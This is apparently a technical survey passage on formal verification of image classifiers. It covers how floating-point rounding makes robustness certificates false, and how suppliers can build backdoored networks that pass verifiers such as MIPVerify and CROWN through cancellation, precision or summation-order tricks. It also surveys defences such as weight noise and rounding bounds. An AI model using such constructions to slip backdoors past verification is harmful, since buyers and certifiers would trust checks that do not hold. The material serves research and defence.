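All these methods start from an image that already exists. For a landing aircraft or a car, the relevant question is often what happens if the camera moves slightly, and proving anything about this requires a formula that connects the camera's position to the pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of a perspective camera to relate an aircraft's state to the image its landing controller receives, and attaches this model to the front of the controller network. Questions about the whole landing system then become several ordinary robustness queries, which existing verifiers can answer.

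In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) consider flat objects, such as traffic signs and runways, which lets them avoid building a full model of the scene. When a pinhole camera views a flat surface from two positions, a formula called a homography maps each point in one image to a point in the other. They combine this formula with interpolation and enclose each pixel's curve between piecewise-linear bounds, much as DeepG does for rotations.

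When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the centre pixel takes its value from a point f·tan ψ pixels away, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° turn shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. Most of the image changes at once, which helps explain why certification rates are low.

| Camera turns sideways by up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
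|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the rate at 5° was 7 percent. For networks that recognize German traffic signs, Durand and colleagues certified no images under any of six camera movements. The verifier reached its time limit in 178 cases across the experiments, which may explain some of these failures. They also tested a network, not trained for robustness, that decides whether a runway is visible. They certified 16 percent of images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1 percent for camera rotations of up to 1°.

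The proofs assume a known lens distortion and an unobstructed flat object. The second view is also interpolated from the first photograph, whereas a real camera would record the scene again, with new sensor noise and perhaps a different exposure. A certificate therefore covers the geometry of the movement but not the rest of image formation.

Complex scenes have no such formula. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a neural network trained to generate an image from the system's physical state. This makes it possible to follow a controller's behaviour over time, but the result applies to the real system only as far as the generated images match the camera's. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the vision system by its error probabilities. It gives a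 probabilistic guarantee and a method to check whether the model fits the environment where the system operates.

No published deterministic proof appears to cover the whole path from a compressed image file, through the deployed decoder, resizer and rounding, to the class that a conventional network assigns. Researchers have verified parts of that path, usually with real-valued arithmetic in place of the library code. Smoothing can cover everything after decoding, but it replaces the classifier with a vote.

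## Rounding errors that defeat certificates for ordinary networks

Even when the preprocessed array lies inside the certified ball, the guarantee can still fail, because the program rounds after nearly every operation and may choose a different class from f. Several research groups have searched for such failures in networks with unaltered weights, where the attacker chooses only the inputs, and found false certificates from several kinds of verifier. Most of these depend on a point where the exact margin is almost zero. Ordinary images seldom come that close to the boundary, but an attacker can search for such points.

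### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w·x + b and chooses the class by its sign. Its exact L2 radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, R = |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Suppose the input is a single number, w is 3 and the score is 2, so R is 2/3. A certifier that rounds to three decimal places returns 0.667. Moving the input by 0.667 towards the boundary lowers the score to 2 − 3 × 0.667 = −0.001, which changes the class, so the certificate is false even if the classifier runs in exact arithmetic.

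A more conservative certifier rounds down and reports 0.666. The exact score at that distance is still positive (0.002), so the certificate is true of f. But if the running program's rounding error can reach 0.003, the program may compute −0.001 and return the other class.

A certificate can fail because of rounding in the certifier's computation or in the network's execution. Many attacks exploit both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

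### One network on 75 machines

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how much the execution of one network varies between machines. In their example, a classifier runs on two Intel processors and one AMD processor. For one input, all three return "shirt", with a confidence of 0.98742348 on the Intel processors and 0.98742346 on the AMD processor. For another, the Intel processors return "shirt" with 0.50000011, while the AMD processor returns "coat" with 0.49999996. Only the second input is close enough to the decision boundary for the difference to change the class. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless as long as the margin is large.

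Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed networks on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow. The same network and input produced up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities. The 64 CPU configurations gave 3 to 16 different results, depending on the network, although each CPU gave the same result every time. The 11 GPU configurations gave 8 to 10 different results, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable on the same machine.

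On CPUs, the differences come mainly from instructions that process several numbers at once, because wider instructions group the terms of a sum differently. The number of cores also matters, because a core with too small a share of the work can't use the widest instructions. The processors fell into five groups with identical outputs when they used two cores, and into three when they used 16 or more.

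On GPUs, the same network can give different outputs for the same input, mainly because the software may choose different convolution algorithms. Before the first run, it times each available algorithm once and keeps the fastest. A busy memory bus can change which one is fastest. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs of the same network on the same input used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs. TensorFlow has an option that selects the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, but GPUs support different algorithms, so outputs can still differ between GPUs.

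The number of different results a network gives across a set of CPUs is a poor guide to their accuracy. One network gave three in float16, nine in float32 and four in float64. Float16 rounds so coarsely that slightly different results often become the same number, which can still be far from the exact score.

Hardware alone can change the result of a simple sum. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, added the squares of 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994, and an H100 returned 0.99999905, 15 float32 steps below the A100's result.

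Schlögl and colleagues found that such differences rarely change how a network classifies natural inputs. However, an attacker can construct inputs whose classification does change, even when pixel values must be whole numbers. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for 8-bit images that one unmodified network classifies differently depending on which library multiplies its matrices. They considered six libraries, including Intel's MKL, NVIDIA's cuBLAS and Apple's Accelerate.

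The search assigns each library a different target class. At every step, it computes a change for each library that would move the image towards that library's target, then applies the average of these changes. Because the targets differ, this brings the image close to the decision boundary. The search rounds the image to 8 bits before evaluating it, so the result is a valid picture. Some of the resulting images get three different classes from different libraries. The attacker needs to know the network's weights and which libraries are in use.

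This attack does not involve a verifier, but if two libraries assign different classes to an image, any certificate whose ball contains that image is false for at least one of the libraries. Restricting inputs to 8-bit pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that different executions of a network agree.

### Dimming an image until the proof barely holds

Jia and Rinard directly attacked certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, for two small convolutional networks trained to resist attacks. The L∞ radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The networks ran in float32, while the verifier's solver worked in float64.

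Tiny input changes make the rounding error fluctuate unpredictably, and their attack exploits this. They changed one pixel value by less than 10^-6, too little to switch any ReLU on or off. In exact arithmetic, the scores would have changed linearly, but the computed scores jumped around. An attacker who finds a point with an almost zero margin can therefore try many small changes until the rounding error happens to push the margin below zero.

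To find such a point, they first dim a certified image by multiplying every pixel value by a factor α between 0 and 1. The smallest margin in the surrounding ball changes continuously with α. So if the ball around the undimmed image has only positive margins and the ball around a darker image contains a negative one, the smallest margin must be just above zero at some brightness in between. A binary search finds two values of α less than 10^-7 apart for which the verifier certifies the brighter image but not the darker one.

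They then use a complete verifier, which returns a counterexample when a claim is false, to look for the point with the smallest margin in the brighter image's ball. They run it on the claim that the margin exceeds some threshold everywhere in the ball, and adjust the threshold until a provable value and an unprovable one are less than 10^-7 apart. The counterexample to the unprovable claim has almost the smallest margin in the ball.

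Finally, they add random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of this point. They keep a change if it lowers the margin computed by the implementation under attack, and stop after 1,000 passes over the image. They check in both float32 and float64 that the search never leaves the ball.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

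| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 | Total, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 | 32 |

Winograd, which has the largest rounding errors, was the easiest to attack. The attack constructs its own borderline images, so its overall success rate of 26 percent does not estimate how often certificates are false. The other 238 cases were not necessarily safe either. The attack failed in those cases because the margin at the starting point was too large, either because the verifier ran out of time before finding a better starting point or because its arithmetic differed from the implementation's.

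The last step succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of these, the implementation misclassified the verifier's worst point before any random changes. The largest starting margin that the search overcame was 3.2 × 10^-4. The experiment doesn't separate rounding in the solver from rounding in the network, and both could contribute.

Because the random changes are about 20,000 times smaller than one pixel level, saving the result as an 8-bit image would erase them. The attack as tested needs a system that accepts floating-point arrays.

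Jia and Rinard also gave the MNIST images to CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the dimmed ones. CROWN's bounds are loose, so it can't certify an image whose smallest margin is barely positive. This suggests that a conservative verifier might be safe from attackers who control only the inputs, although Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN when they also designed the network.

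### Searching among neighbouring numbers

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that the dimming attack violates a certificate for a synthetic image, and that its adversarial point lies outside the certified ball around the original image. Their own attack starts from unmodified test images.

For a linear classifier, the nearest point on the boundary lies in the direction of the weight vector w or opposite to it. The attack moves the input towards that point by the full certified radius, which brings the score almost to zero. It then adjusts each coordinate of this perturbation by zero, one or two floating-point steps up or down, testing thousands of random combinations. The attack succeeds if an adjusted perturbation changes the class and its length does not exceed the certified radius.

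Computing that length also involves rounding, so the researchers use two threat models. In the weak model, the length computed in ordinary floating point must not exceed the radius. In the strong model, a proved upper bound on the exact length must not exceed the radius. An input that succeeds in the weak model may lie very slightly outside the ball, so only a success in the strong model proves that the certificate is false.

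For neural networks, the attack follows the network's local gradient in small steps until the class changes. It then runs the verifier on a ball whose radius equals the computed distance to the resulting adversarial image. The attack succeeds if the verifier certifies the ball.

| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | Exact formula | levels off near 50% | levels off near 5% |
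| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, positive hidden weights | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, positive hidden weights | Mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, ordinary training | Mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |

In the artificial networks with positive hidden weights, every hidden unit stays on, so the network behaves like a linear function and the best attack direction is known. In the last row, which is more relevant to ordinary networks, the solver certified 1,531 of the 9,671 balls that had an adversarial image at their computed radius.

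Jin and colleagues attribute the 50 percent limit for random linear classifiers to the direction of rounding. The certifier is about equally likely to round the radius up or down, and the attack can succeed only when it rounds up. In float64, the radius is then too large by around 10^-15.

The attack gains very little on the digit classifiers. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 pixel levels, and the attack changed its class with a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924. The classifier would have changed its decision at almost the same distance anyway. The strong model rules out more of these borderline cases, and the attack succeeded on only 11 of the 45 classifiers in that model, compared with 44 in the weak model.

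The proposed remedy is to round in the safe direction at every step, so that the certifier obtains an interval containing the exact radius and reports its lower end. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers failed in both threat models. The remedy covers only the certifier's own rounding, so the absence of successful attacks does not prove execution agreement.

### An exact certifier and a program that rounds

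Murray isolated the effect of execution by using a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic, so the certifier itself introduces no rounding error. The certifier is also conservative because it uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, which usually overstates how fast the margin can fall near a particular image. As with CROWN, one might expect this conservatism to absorb rounding errors.

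Murray first searched for false certificates. The search starts from a test image and uses DeepFool to cross the decision boundary. It then bisects the line between the two points to find a certified point x and a second point x′ that the program classifies differently, at a distance equal to the certified radius. Finally, it moves x as far from x′ as the certificate allows. Murray tested three networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stopped the search after 30 pairs for each. An independent check in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair.

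| Format of the running program | Unit roundoff | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | 6 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | 1 × 10^-16 | 1 × 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The smallest radii are close to the unit roundoff in every format, and the largest are about 20 to 50 times as large. In float32, even the largest radius is only about 1/2,000 of a pixel level, so a ball of that radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. In float16, the largest radius is about 2.3 levels, which is enough to change five pixel values by one level each. The points Murray found were not restricted to whole-number pixel values, but float16 errors are evidently large enough to matter at the scale of real images.

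The second search tested the radii that users would certify, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, a gradient-based attack searched the ball for another 8-bit image that the float32 program would classify differently. The attack took 200 steps from each of five starting points and rounded the image to whole-number pixel values after every step. It found no such image for any of the three networks.

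Murray explains the difference between the two searches by comparing the rounding errors with two reserves. The certifier accepts an image x if the margin computed there, m(x), exceeds Lε, the largest drop that the Lipschitz constant L allows within radius ε. The first reserve is the slack, m(x) − Lε. The second is the conservatism of the check. If the exact margin falls by only Δ between x and x′, the certifier has overestimated the drop by Lε − Δ. If e and e′ are the sizes of the rounding errors in the margins at x and x′, the computed margin at x′ satisfies

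m(x′) ≥ slack + conservatism − e − e′.

The program can therefore change its decision only if the two rounding errors together are at least as large as the two reserves.

Suppose the computed margin at x is 0.50, Lε is 0.30 and the exact margin falls by 0.10 from x to x′. The slack and the conservatism are then both 0.20, so the rounding errors would have to total 0.40 to defeat the certificate. Float32 errors in these networks are far smaller.

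At a tiny radius, a certificate can have almost no room for rounding errors. If L is 1 and ε is 10^-6, the conservatism is at most 10^-6 for a margin that falls towards x′. An attacker can also choose an x that barely passes the check, which leaves almost no slack. Rounding errors don't shrink with the radius, so they exceed the remaining room once the radius is small enough. A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the extra allowance is also proportional to ε.

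The second search supports using such certificates for these networks, formats and radii, but it doesn't prove that they are safe, because a gradient-based attack can miss points that an exhaustive search would find. The certifier also doesn't check the size of the rounding errors, so it would issue the same certificates for a network whose errors were much larger. Murray confirmed this by altering the networks' weights.

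### Certifying a slightly smaller radius

Jia and Rinard consider the proposal to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. They reject it as a guarantee, although it would probably defeat many of the attacks above.

Suppose a linear classifier's exact radius is R and its certified radius is R − γ. The exact score is then at least ‖w‖γ in absolute value throughout the smaller ball. If the running program's score differs from the exact score by at most d, the program outputs the right class everywhere in that ball when γ > d/‖w‖. If the certifier may have overestimated R, γ must also cover that error.

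With a ‖w‖ of 1 and a rounding error of 10^-6, reducing the certified radius by 10^-5 is ample. For the digit classifier, any reduction greater than 10^-13 would exclude the adversarial image that Jin and colleagues found. Murray's float32 counterexamples all have radii of at most about 2 × 10^-6, so a reduction of 10^-5 would leave nothing to certify at those radii. Ordinary networks have small rounding errors and margins that usually change quickly enough near the boundary, so a modest reduction will often work.

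However, choosing a sufficient γ requires a value for d, the deviation bound that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. It also requires a lower limit on how quickly the margin grows as the ball shrinks. For a linear classifier, ‖w‖ provides this limit, but a neural network may not have one. If all the hidden units that affect the margin are off throughout the ball, the margin is constant there. Shrinking the radius from 0.1 to 0.09999 then leaves a margin of 10^-9 unchanged, and float32 rounding can still reverse its sign.

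In Jia and Rinard's hardest successful case, the search overcame a starting margin of 3.2 × 10^-4. Reducing the radius by 10^-5 would raise the smallest margin that much only if the margin changed by 32 per unit of radius. Such a rate may be necessary, and some networks may have it, but a verifier that proves only that the margin is positive doesn't check it.

Jin and colleagues argue that attacks can succeed even after the certifier subtracts 0.1 from the radius. They construct a linear classifier with up to 1,000 inputs, in which every weight is 3.3 × 10^-9 and the bias and every input value are 3.3 × 10^9. The error in the computed radius reaches about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 is far too little to correct it.

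The numbers in this example are extreme. With 1,000 inputs, the radius is about 3 × 10^16, so an error of 1,000 is only about 3 parts in 10^14. Neighbouring float64 numbers of that size are 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 leaves the stored radius unchanged. No image classifier has pixel values in the billions. The example shows that a fixed reduction is not safe for every classifier, but it is weak evidence about whether 0.1 would be enough for an ordinary one.

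Reducing the radius by a fixed percentage doesn't work in general either, because no percentage is large enough for every case where large terms in the score nearly cancel and the rounding error can exceed the score itself. It would work in this example, where even one part in a million is much larger than the relative error.

Jia and Rinard also consider requiring a minimum margin instead of reducing the radius. This is closer to what execution agreement requires, because rounding acts on the scores. A threshold of 10^-4 would have ruled out most of the certificates that their attack refuted, but not necessarily the one where the search overcame a margin of 3.2 × 10^-4. A guessed threshold therefore has the same weakness as a guessed reduction in radius. The threshold provides a guarantee only if the verifier's arithmetic is sound and the threshold exceeds the combined deviation bounds of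 the two scores.

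## Networks built to pass verification and behave differently when run

To refute a certificate for an ordinary network, an attacker has to find a point where the margin is smaller than a tiny rounding error. Someone who chooses the weights can enlarge the rounding error instead. Adding and then subtracting a large constant changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it can erase smaller terms, such as the 1 in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

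A supplier might win approval for a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input or operating condition switches on. Jia and Rinard give the example of an organization that accepts a network from an untrusted supplier only if a verifier proves it robust. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) raises the same concern about official certification.

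### A solver that loses a 1

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify with a small network that has one input between 0 and 1. For inputs in the lower half of that range, one neuron adds a constant ω of at least 2^54, −ω, and 1. The deployed program adds the 1 last, so it computes ω − ω + 1 = 1, the exact answer. MIPVerify passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which may combine the terms in another order. If the solver computes ω + 1 − ω in float64, the first addition rounds away the 1 and the result is 0.

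The network chooses one class when this neuron outputs 1 and the other when it outputs 0. For inputs in the upper half of the range, the neuron outputs 0 regardless of the order in which its terms are added. A solver that loses the 1 therefore computes 0 for every input and treats the network as if it always chose the same class. The researchers ran MIPVerify with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK) on 8,500 networks, made by combining 17 values of ω with 500 values of another weight. In every case, MIPVerify reported that the class never changes.

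The program agrees with f in this attack, but the first premise fails because the certificate is false of f. A verifier with exact arithmetic would avoid this error. However, Zombori and colleagues warn that a verifier more precise than the network is open to the opposite attack, in which the network's rounding causes behaviour that the verifier's calculation doesn't include.

They also added the construction to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the classifier changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so accuracy on the test set stayed at 98.11 percent. But in every test image, a change within the L∞ radius of 0.1 can trigger the backdoor, so MIPVerify should have certified none of them. It reported counterexamples for only 4.38 percent, the same as for the original network. Restricting pixels to whole-number levels would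 not prevent this, because the trigger needs a change of 13 levels and the radius allows 25.

Two ordinary attacks found adversarial examples that the complete verifier had missed, one on more than 30 percent of the images and the other on more than 90 percent. When the trigger was a pattern of nine pixels, both attacks succeeded on less than 3 percent of the images, the same as on the original network. Testing with attacks is therefore a useful second check, but a supplier can design the trigger to evade it.

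In preliminary tests on the same classifier, nnenum, another verifier, wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe and returned "unknown" for the rest. RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed-integer solver, wrongly declared 33 of 980 safe. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, did not wrongly declare the small network safe, but it couldn't process the image classifier.

### A neuron held at zero

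CROWN's bounds are loose, so it did not certify any of Jia and Rinard's dimmed images. Jia and Rinard instead defeated it with a network for which its bounds are tight. When all the ReLUs in a layer are active, CROWN merges that layer with the next one, since two linear steps are equivalent to one. It computes the combined weights in advance, whereas the deployed program evaluates the layers one at a time and rounds at every step.

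In Jia and Rinard's network, the early ReLUs are active for every input in the ball. They feed a last ReLU, u, whose bias makes its largest possible input zero, so in exact arithmetic u outputs 0 everywhere in the ball. The network compares this output with a fixed score of 10^-7, which is larger and so determines the decision. A rounding error slightly above 10^-7 in u's input reverses the decision.

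CROWN certified the ball. The attack started at the corner of the ball where u's input is largest and made small random changes. It found an adversarial input for all five PyTorch implementations of convolution.

No fixed minimum margin would prevent this attack, because the supplier chooses the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores by 10^7, for example, raises the exact margin from 10^-7 to 1 and enlarges the rounding error by the same factor.

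### Sums that depend on precision or order

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the software and hardware that run them. Each network contains a neuron with constant inputs, so the neuron's exact output is the same for every image. Its computed output depends only on how the program adds the terms, and the network changes its predictions when that output takes a particular value.

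In the table, ω is the number above which neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2 apart (2^24 in float32). The default order is left to right.

| Variant | Terms in the default order | Exact sum | Sum in the default order | Sum that changes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 1 | 0 in float32, 1 in float64 | 0 in one version, 1 in the other |
| Order1 | Fifteen repeats of: ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times | 15 | 0 | Anything except 0 |
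| Order2 | 1/256 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 1 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

In Order3, the default order adds the 512 ones first. The format can store ω + 512 exactly, so subtracting ω returns 512. If ω comes first, the program adds the ones to it one at a time, and each ω + 1 rounds back to ω. All 512 ones are lost, and the final sum is 0. The same happens if ω comes second. If it comes third, two ones have already been added to make 2, which is not lost to rounding. Few orders of addition therefore give 0, which makes this variant the hardest for a verifier to detect.

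The researchers added these sums to the MNIST classifier Zombori and colleagues had used. When the sum takes the chosen value, every prediction shifts to a different class. The version that responds to float32 had an accuracy of 98.11 percent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. For the other version, the two figures were reversed. Accuracy stays slightly above zero because the shift corrects a few images the original network misclassifies.

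They tested the order variants in eight environments, one for each combination of library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). Order1 changed the predictions in five of them. With PyTorch on the GPU, its accuracy was 0.11 percent for single images and 98.11 percent for batches of ten. With Flux on the CPU, its accuracy was high for single images and low for batches of ten. Order2 changed the predictions only for single images with Flux on the GPU, and Order3 never changed them.

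The verifiers then checked the first 100 MNIST test images at an L∞ radius of 0.1. In the table, "found" means the verifier certified no images, and "missed" means it issued certificates despite the changed behaviour.

| Verifier | Its own arithmetic | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed |
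| β-CROWN with branching, three configurations | 32-bit or 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | 64-bit | missed | found | found | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | 64-bit | missed | found | found | missed |

All ten configurations missed the precision variant and Order3. They certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images on the precision variant, about as many as on the original network.

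Some of these tools ignore rounding errors in their own arithmetic, but DeepPoly and DeepZ round their bounds outward and failed too. Every step of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is exact in float64, so outward rounding leaves the interval at [1, 1]. A float32 program returns 0, which is outside that interval. For Order3, the default order also gives an exact interval, [512, 512]. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that an interval computed in one order may exclude the result of computing in another order.

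The success on Order1 is weaker evidence than it seems. Order1's exact sum is 15, so f itself makes the changed predictions, and any verifier that is sound for f cannot issue the certificates. With Order2 and Order3, the exact sum does not change the predictions, so the certificates are correct for f even though some executions violate them. The researchers attribute the detections of Order2 to luck, because DeepPoly and DeepZ use wider intervals and may add the terms in a different order.

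The 32-bit configuration of β-CROWN was tested on the version that changes its predictions when the sum is 1. Since the sum is also 1 in exact arithmetic, this configuration certified images that f misclassifies. Its error came from the verifier's own arithmetic, whereas the 64-bit verifiers gave results that were correct for f but did not hold for a float32 deployment.

### Large biases and ordinary test images

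Murray obtained false certificates without a hidden switch by adding the same large bias to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a trained network and giving the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, the scores change only slightly, because a few ReLUs that used to be off now pass small values. The Lipschitz constants do not depend on the biases, so the certifier's estimate of how fast the margin can fall stays the same.

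For the MNIST network, the added bias was 10^6. Neighbouring float32 numbers of that size are 1/16 apart, so the program stores a hidden value of 0.37 as 1,000,000.375 instead of 1,000,000.37. The output layer then multiplies these inflated values by its weights and adds the products, which causes rounding errors proportional to the products' size. Subtracting the compensating bias removes the constant but leaves the errors, which are about a million times as large as in the original network.

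Murray ran the same search for 8-bit adversarial images that had found nothing on the three original networks. This time it refuted certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

| Network | Added bias | L2 radius | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^6 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 10^6 | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10^6 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

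The certifier had issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Both images in every pair have whole-number pixel values, and an exact calculation confirmed that each pair lies within the radius. The counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss adversarial images.

The altered MNIST network classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the original 98.40 percent. The other two altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. An accuracy test would therefore give a buyer little reason to suspect these networks. The same test would immediately expose the networks that Szász and colleagues tested if the buyer ran it in the environment where the predictions change. They note, however, that a supplier could also make the change depend on a pixel value, so that ordinary test images might never trigger it.

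### How much this matters between parties who trust each other

A team that trains, verifies and deploys its own network faces little risk from these constructions, because training is very unlikely to produce two weights near 10^17 that cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of the original MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, and MIPVerify's answer stayed the same for every test image. Some answers would have changed if the network had depended on a delicate cancellation. The remaining risk for such a team is the rounding error of ordinary networks, which is much smaller but still has no proved bound.

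Numerical problems can occur even without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work in which MIPVerify returned "not a number" for networks that had been pruned, meaning their unimportant weights had been removed.

The situation is different when the supplier of the weights benefits from the certificate. An attacker who exploits summation order must know the deployment environment, but a supplier who also provides the software can choose it. The precision attack requires much less and succeeds if the buyer verifies in 64-bit arithmetic and deploys in 32-bit. Murray's construction needs only a float32 deployment and someone who can submit chosen images.

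### Checks on the weights

The simplest check is to look for very large weights, which Szász and colleagues concede would expose their networks. However, Zombori and colleagues spread their constant, ω, over 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to ω. For ω = 2^54, the typical weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. At that value, between 92 and 99 percent of the networks still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and with larger constants all of them did.

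Limiting individual weights is therefore not enough. A check on the size of the values inside the network is harder to evade, because those values still grow to ω. The rounding bound that holds for every order of addition reflects this growth, since it scales with the terms' absolute values. For the Order3 sum in float32, the absolute values of the 514 terms add up to about 2^25, so the possible error is about 1,028. The exact sum is 512, so the bound does not exclude a result of 0. It does not exclude 0 for the three-term precision sum either, where the possible error is about 6 and the exact sum is 1.

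A verifier that includes such bounds cannot issue the certificate in either case, whether or not it detects an attack. When Murray added rounding bounds to his certifier, it certified no images at the usual radii on the three networks with inflated biases. This removed every certificate that his search had refuted, along with certificates for images that may well be robust.

To defend against exact cancellation with less computation, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing each weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. With ω = 2^54, the two large terms then differ by millions instead of cancelling, so the added 1 no longer matters. In about half of the cases the difference is negative, which permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. When the backdoor still worked in the MNIST classifier, MIPVerify found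 it for 98.3 percent of the test images. When the noise has disabled the backdoor, the approval is valid if it applies to the altered network instead of the original.

The noise must be large enough, relative to the constant, to disturb a sum that depends on a 1. For a constant of 2^24, noise of one part in a billion is 0.017, which is too little. Noise of one part in 100,000 would shift the sum by up to about 335, and the original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11 percent at that level. Noise would not repair Murray's networks, however, because the large biases and their rounding errors would remain. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks could evade the defence.

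### Checks on the environment

A buyer can also restrict how the network runs. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation covers the deployed program if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the program. The buyer then has to fix every setting that can affect the order of addition, including the batch size, because changing the batch from one image to ten was enough to switch Order1 on or off.

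Libraries choose the order of addition internally, so reading the settings may not reveal it. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations despite small numerical differences, describes a tool called FPRev that recovers the order used by a given combination of software and hardware. It also cites libraries that make operations reproducible, but considerably slower, and that require considerable engineering work.

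Reproducible results can still be wrong. On one fixed machine, Murray's altered networks could return the same wrong class every time, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic would still approve them. Fixing the environment rules out these attacks only if the verifier also accounts for that environment's rounding.

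## Randomized smoothing with finite-precision noise

Rounding errors inside the classifier can invalidate other certificates but not those from randomized smoothing, whose proof holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the proof also assumes that the noise is drawn and added to the image exactly, and a computer rounds in both steps. Voráček and Hein, in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding in the addition alone can produce false certificates, and they propose a repair for images with integer pixel values.

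### The certificate and its premise

Smoothing certifies an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the winning class's probability that usually holds with 99.9 percent confidence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this formula for every p above one half. For example, a p of 0.841 gives a radius of σ. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the 2019 paper's procedure used up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which amounts to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images.

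The proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily, a premise that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states. Suppose each input is a single number, the two inputs are 0.82 apart, and σ is 0.5. Their bell curves then share about 41 percent of their area. If 99.41 percent of the noisy copies of one input receive class 1, at least 81 percent of the noisy copies of the other must receive it too, regardless of the base classifier.

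The base classifier may be random, but its output must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. A program that returned class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards could obtain a false certificate. The deployed system must also use the base classifier that produced the votes. If a new processor or library changes the program's outputs, the program is a different base classifier and the old certificate no longer applies.

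### A sum that reveals where it started

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds noise to 0.824. To produce a result near 0.012, the noise must be near −0.812, where neighbouring numbers are 0.001 apart. The result can therefore be 0.011, 0.012 or 0.013, but not 0.0123. Anyone who sees 0.0123 knows the computer didn't start from 0.824. It could have started from 0, since adding noise to 0 can produce 0.0123.

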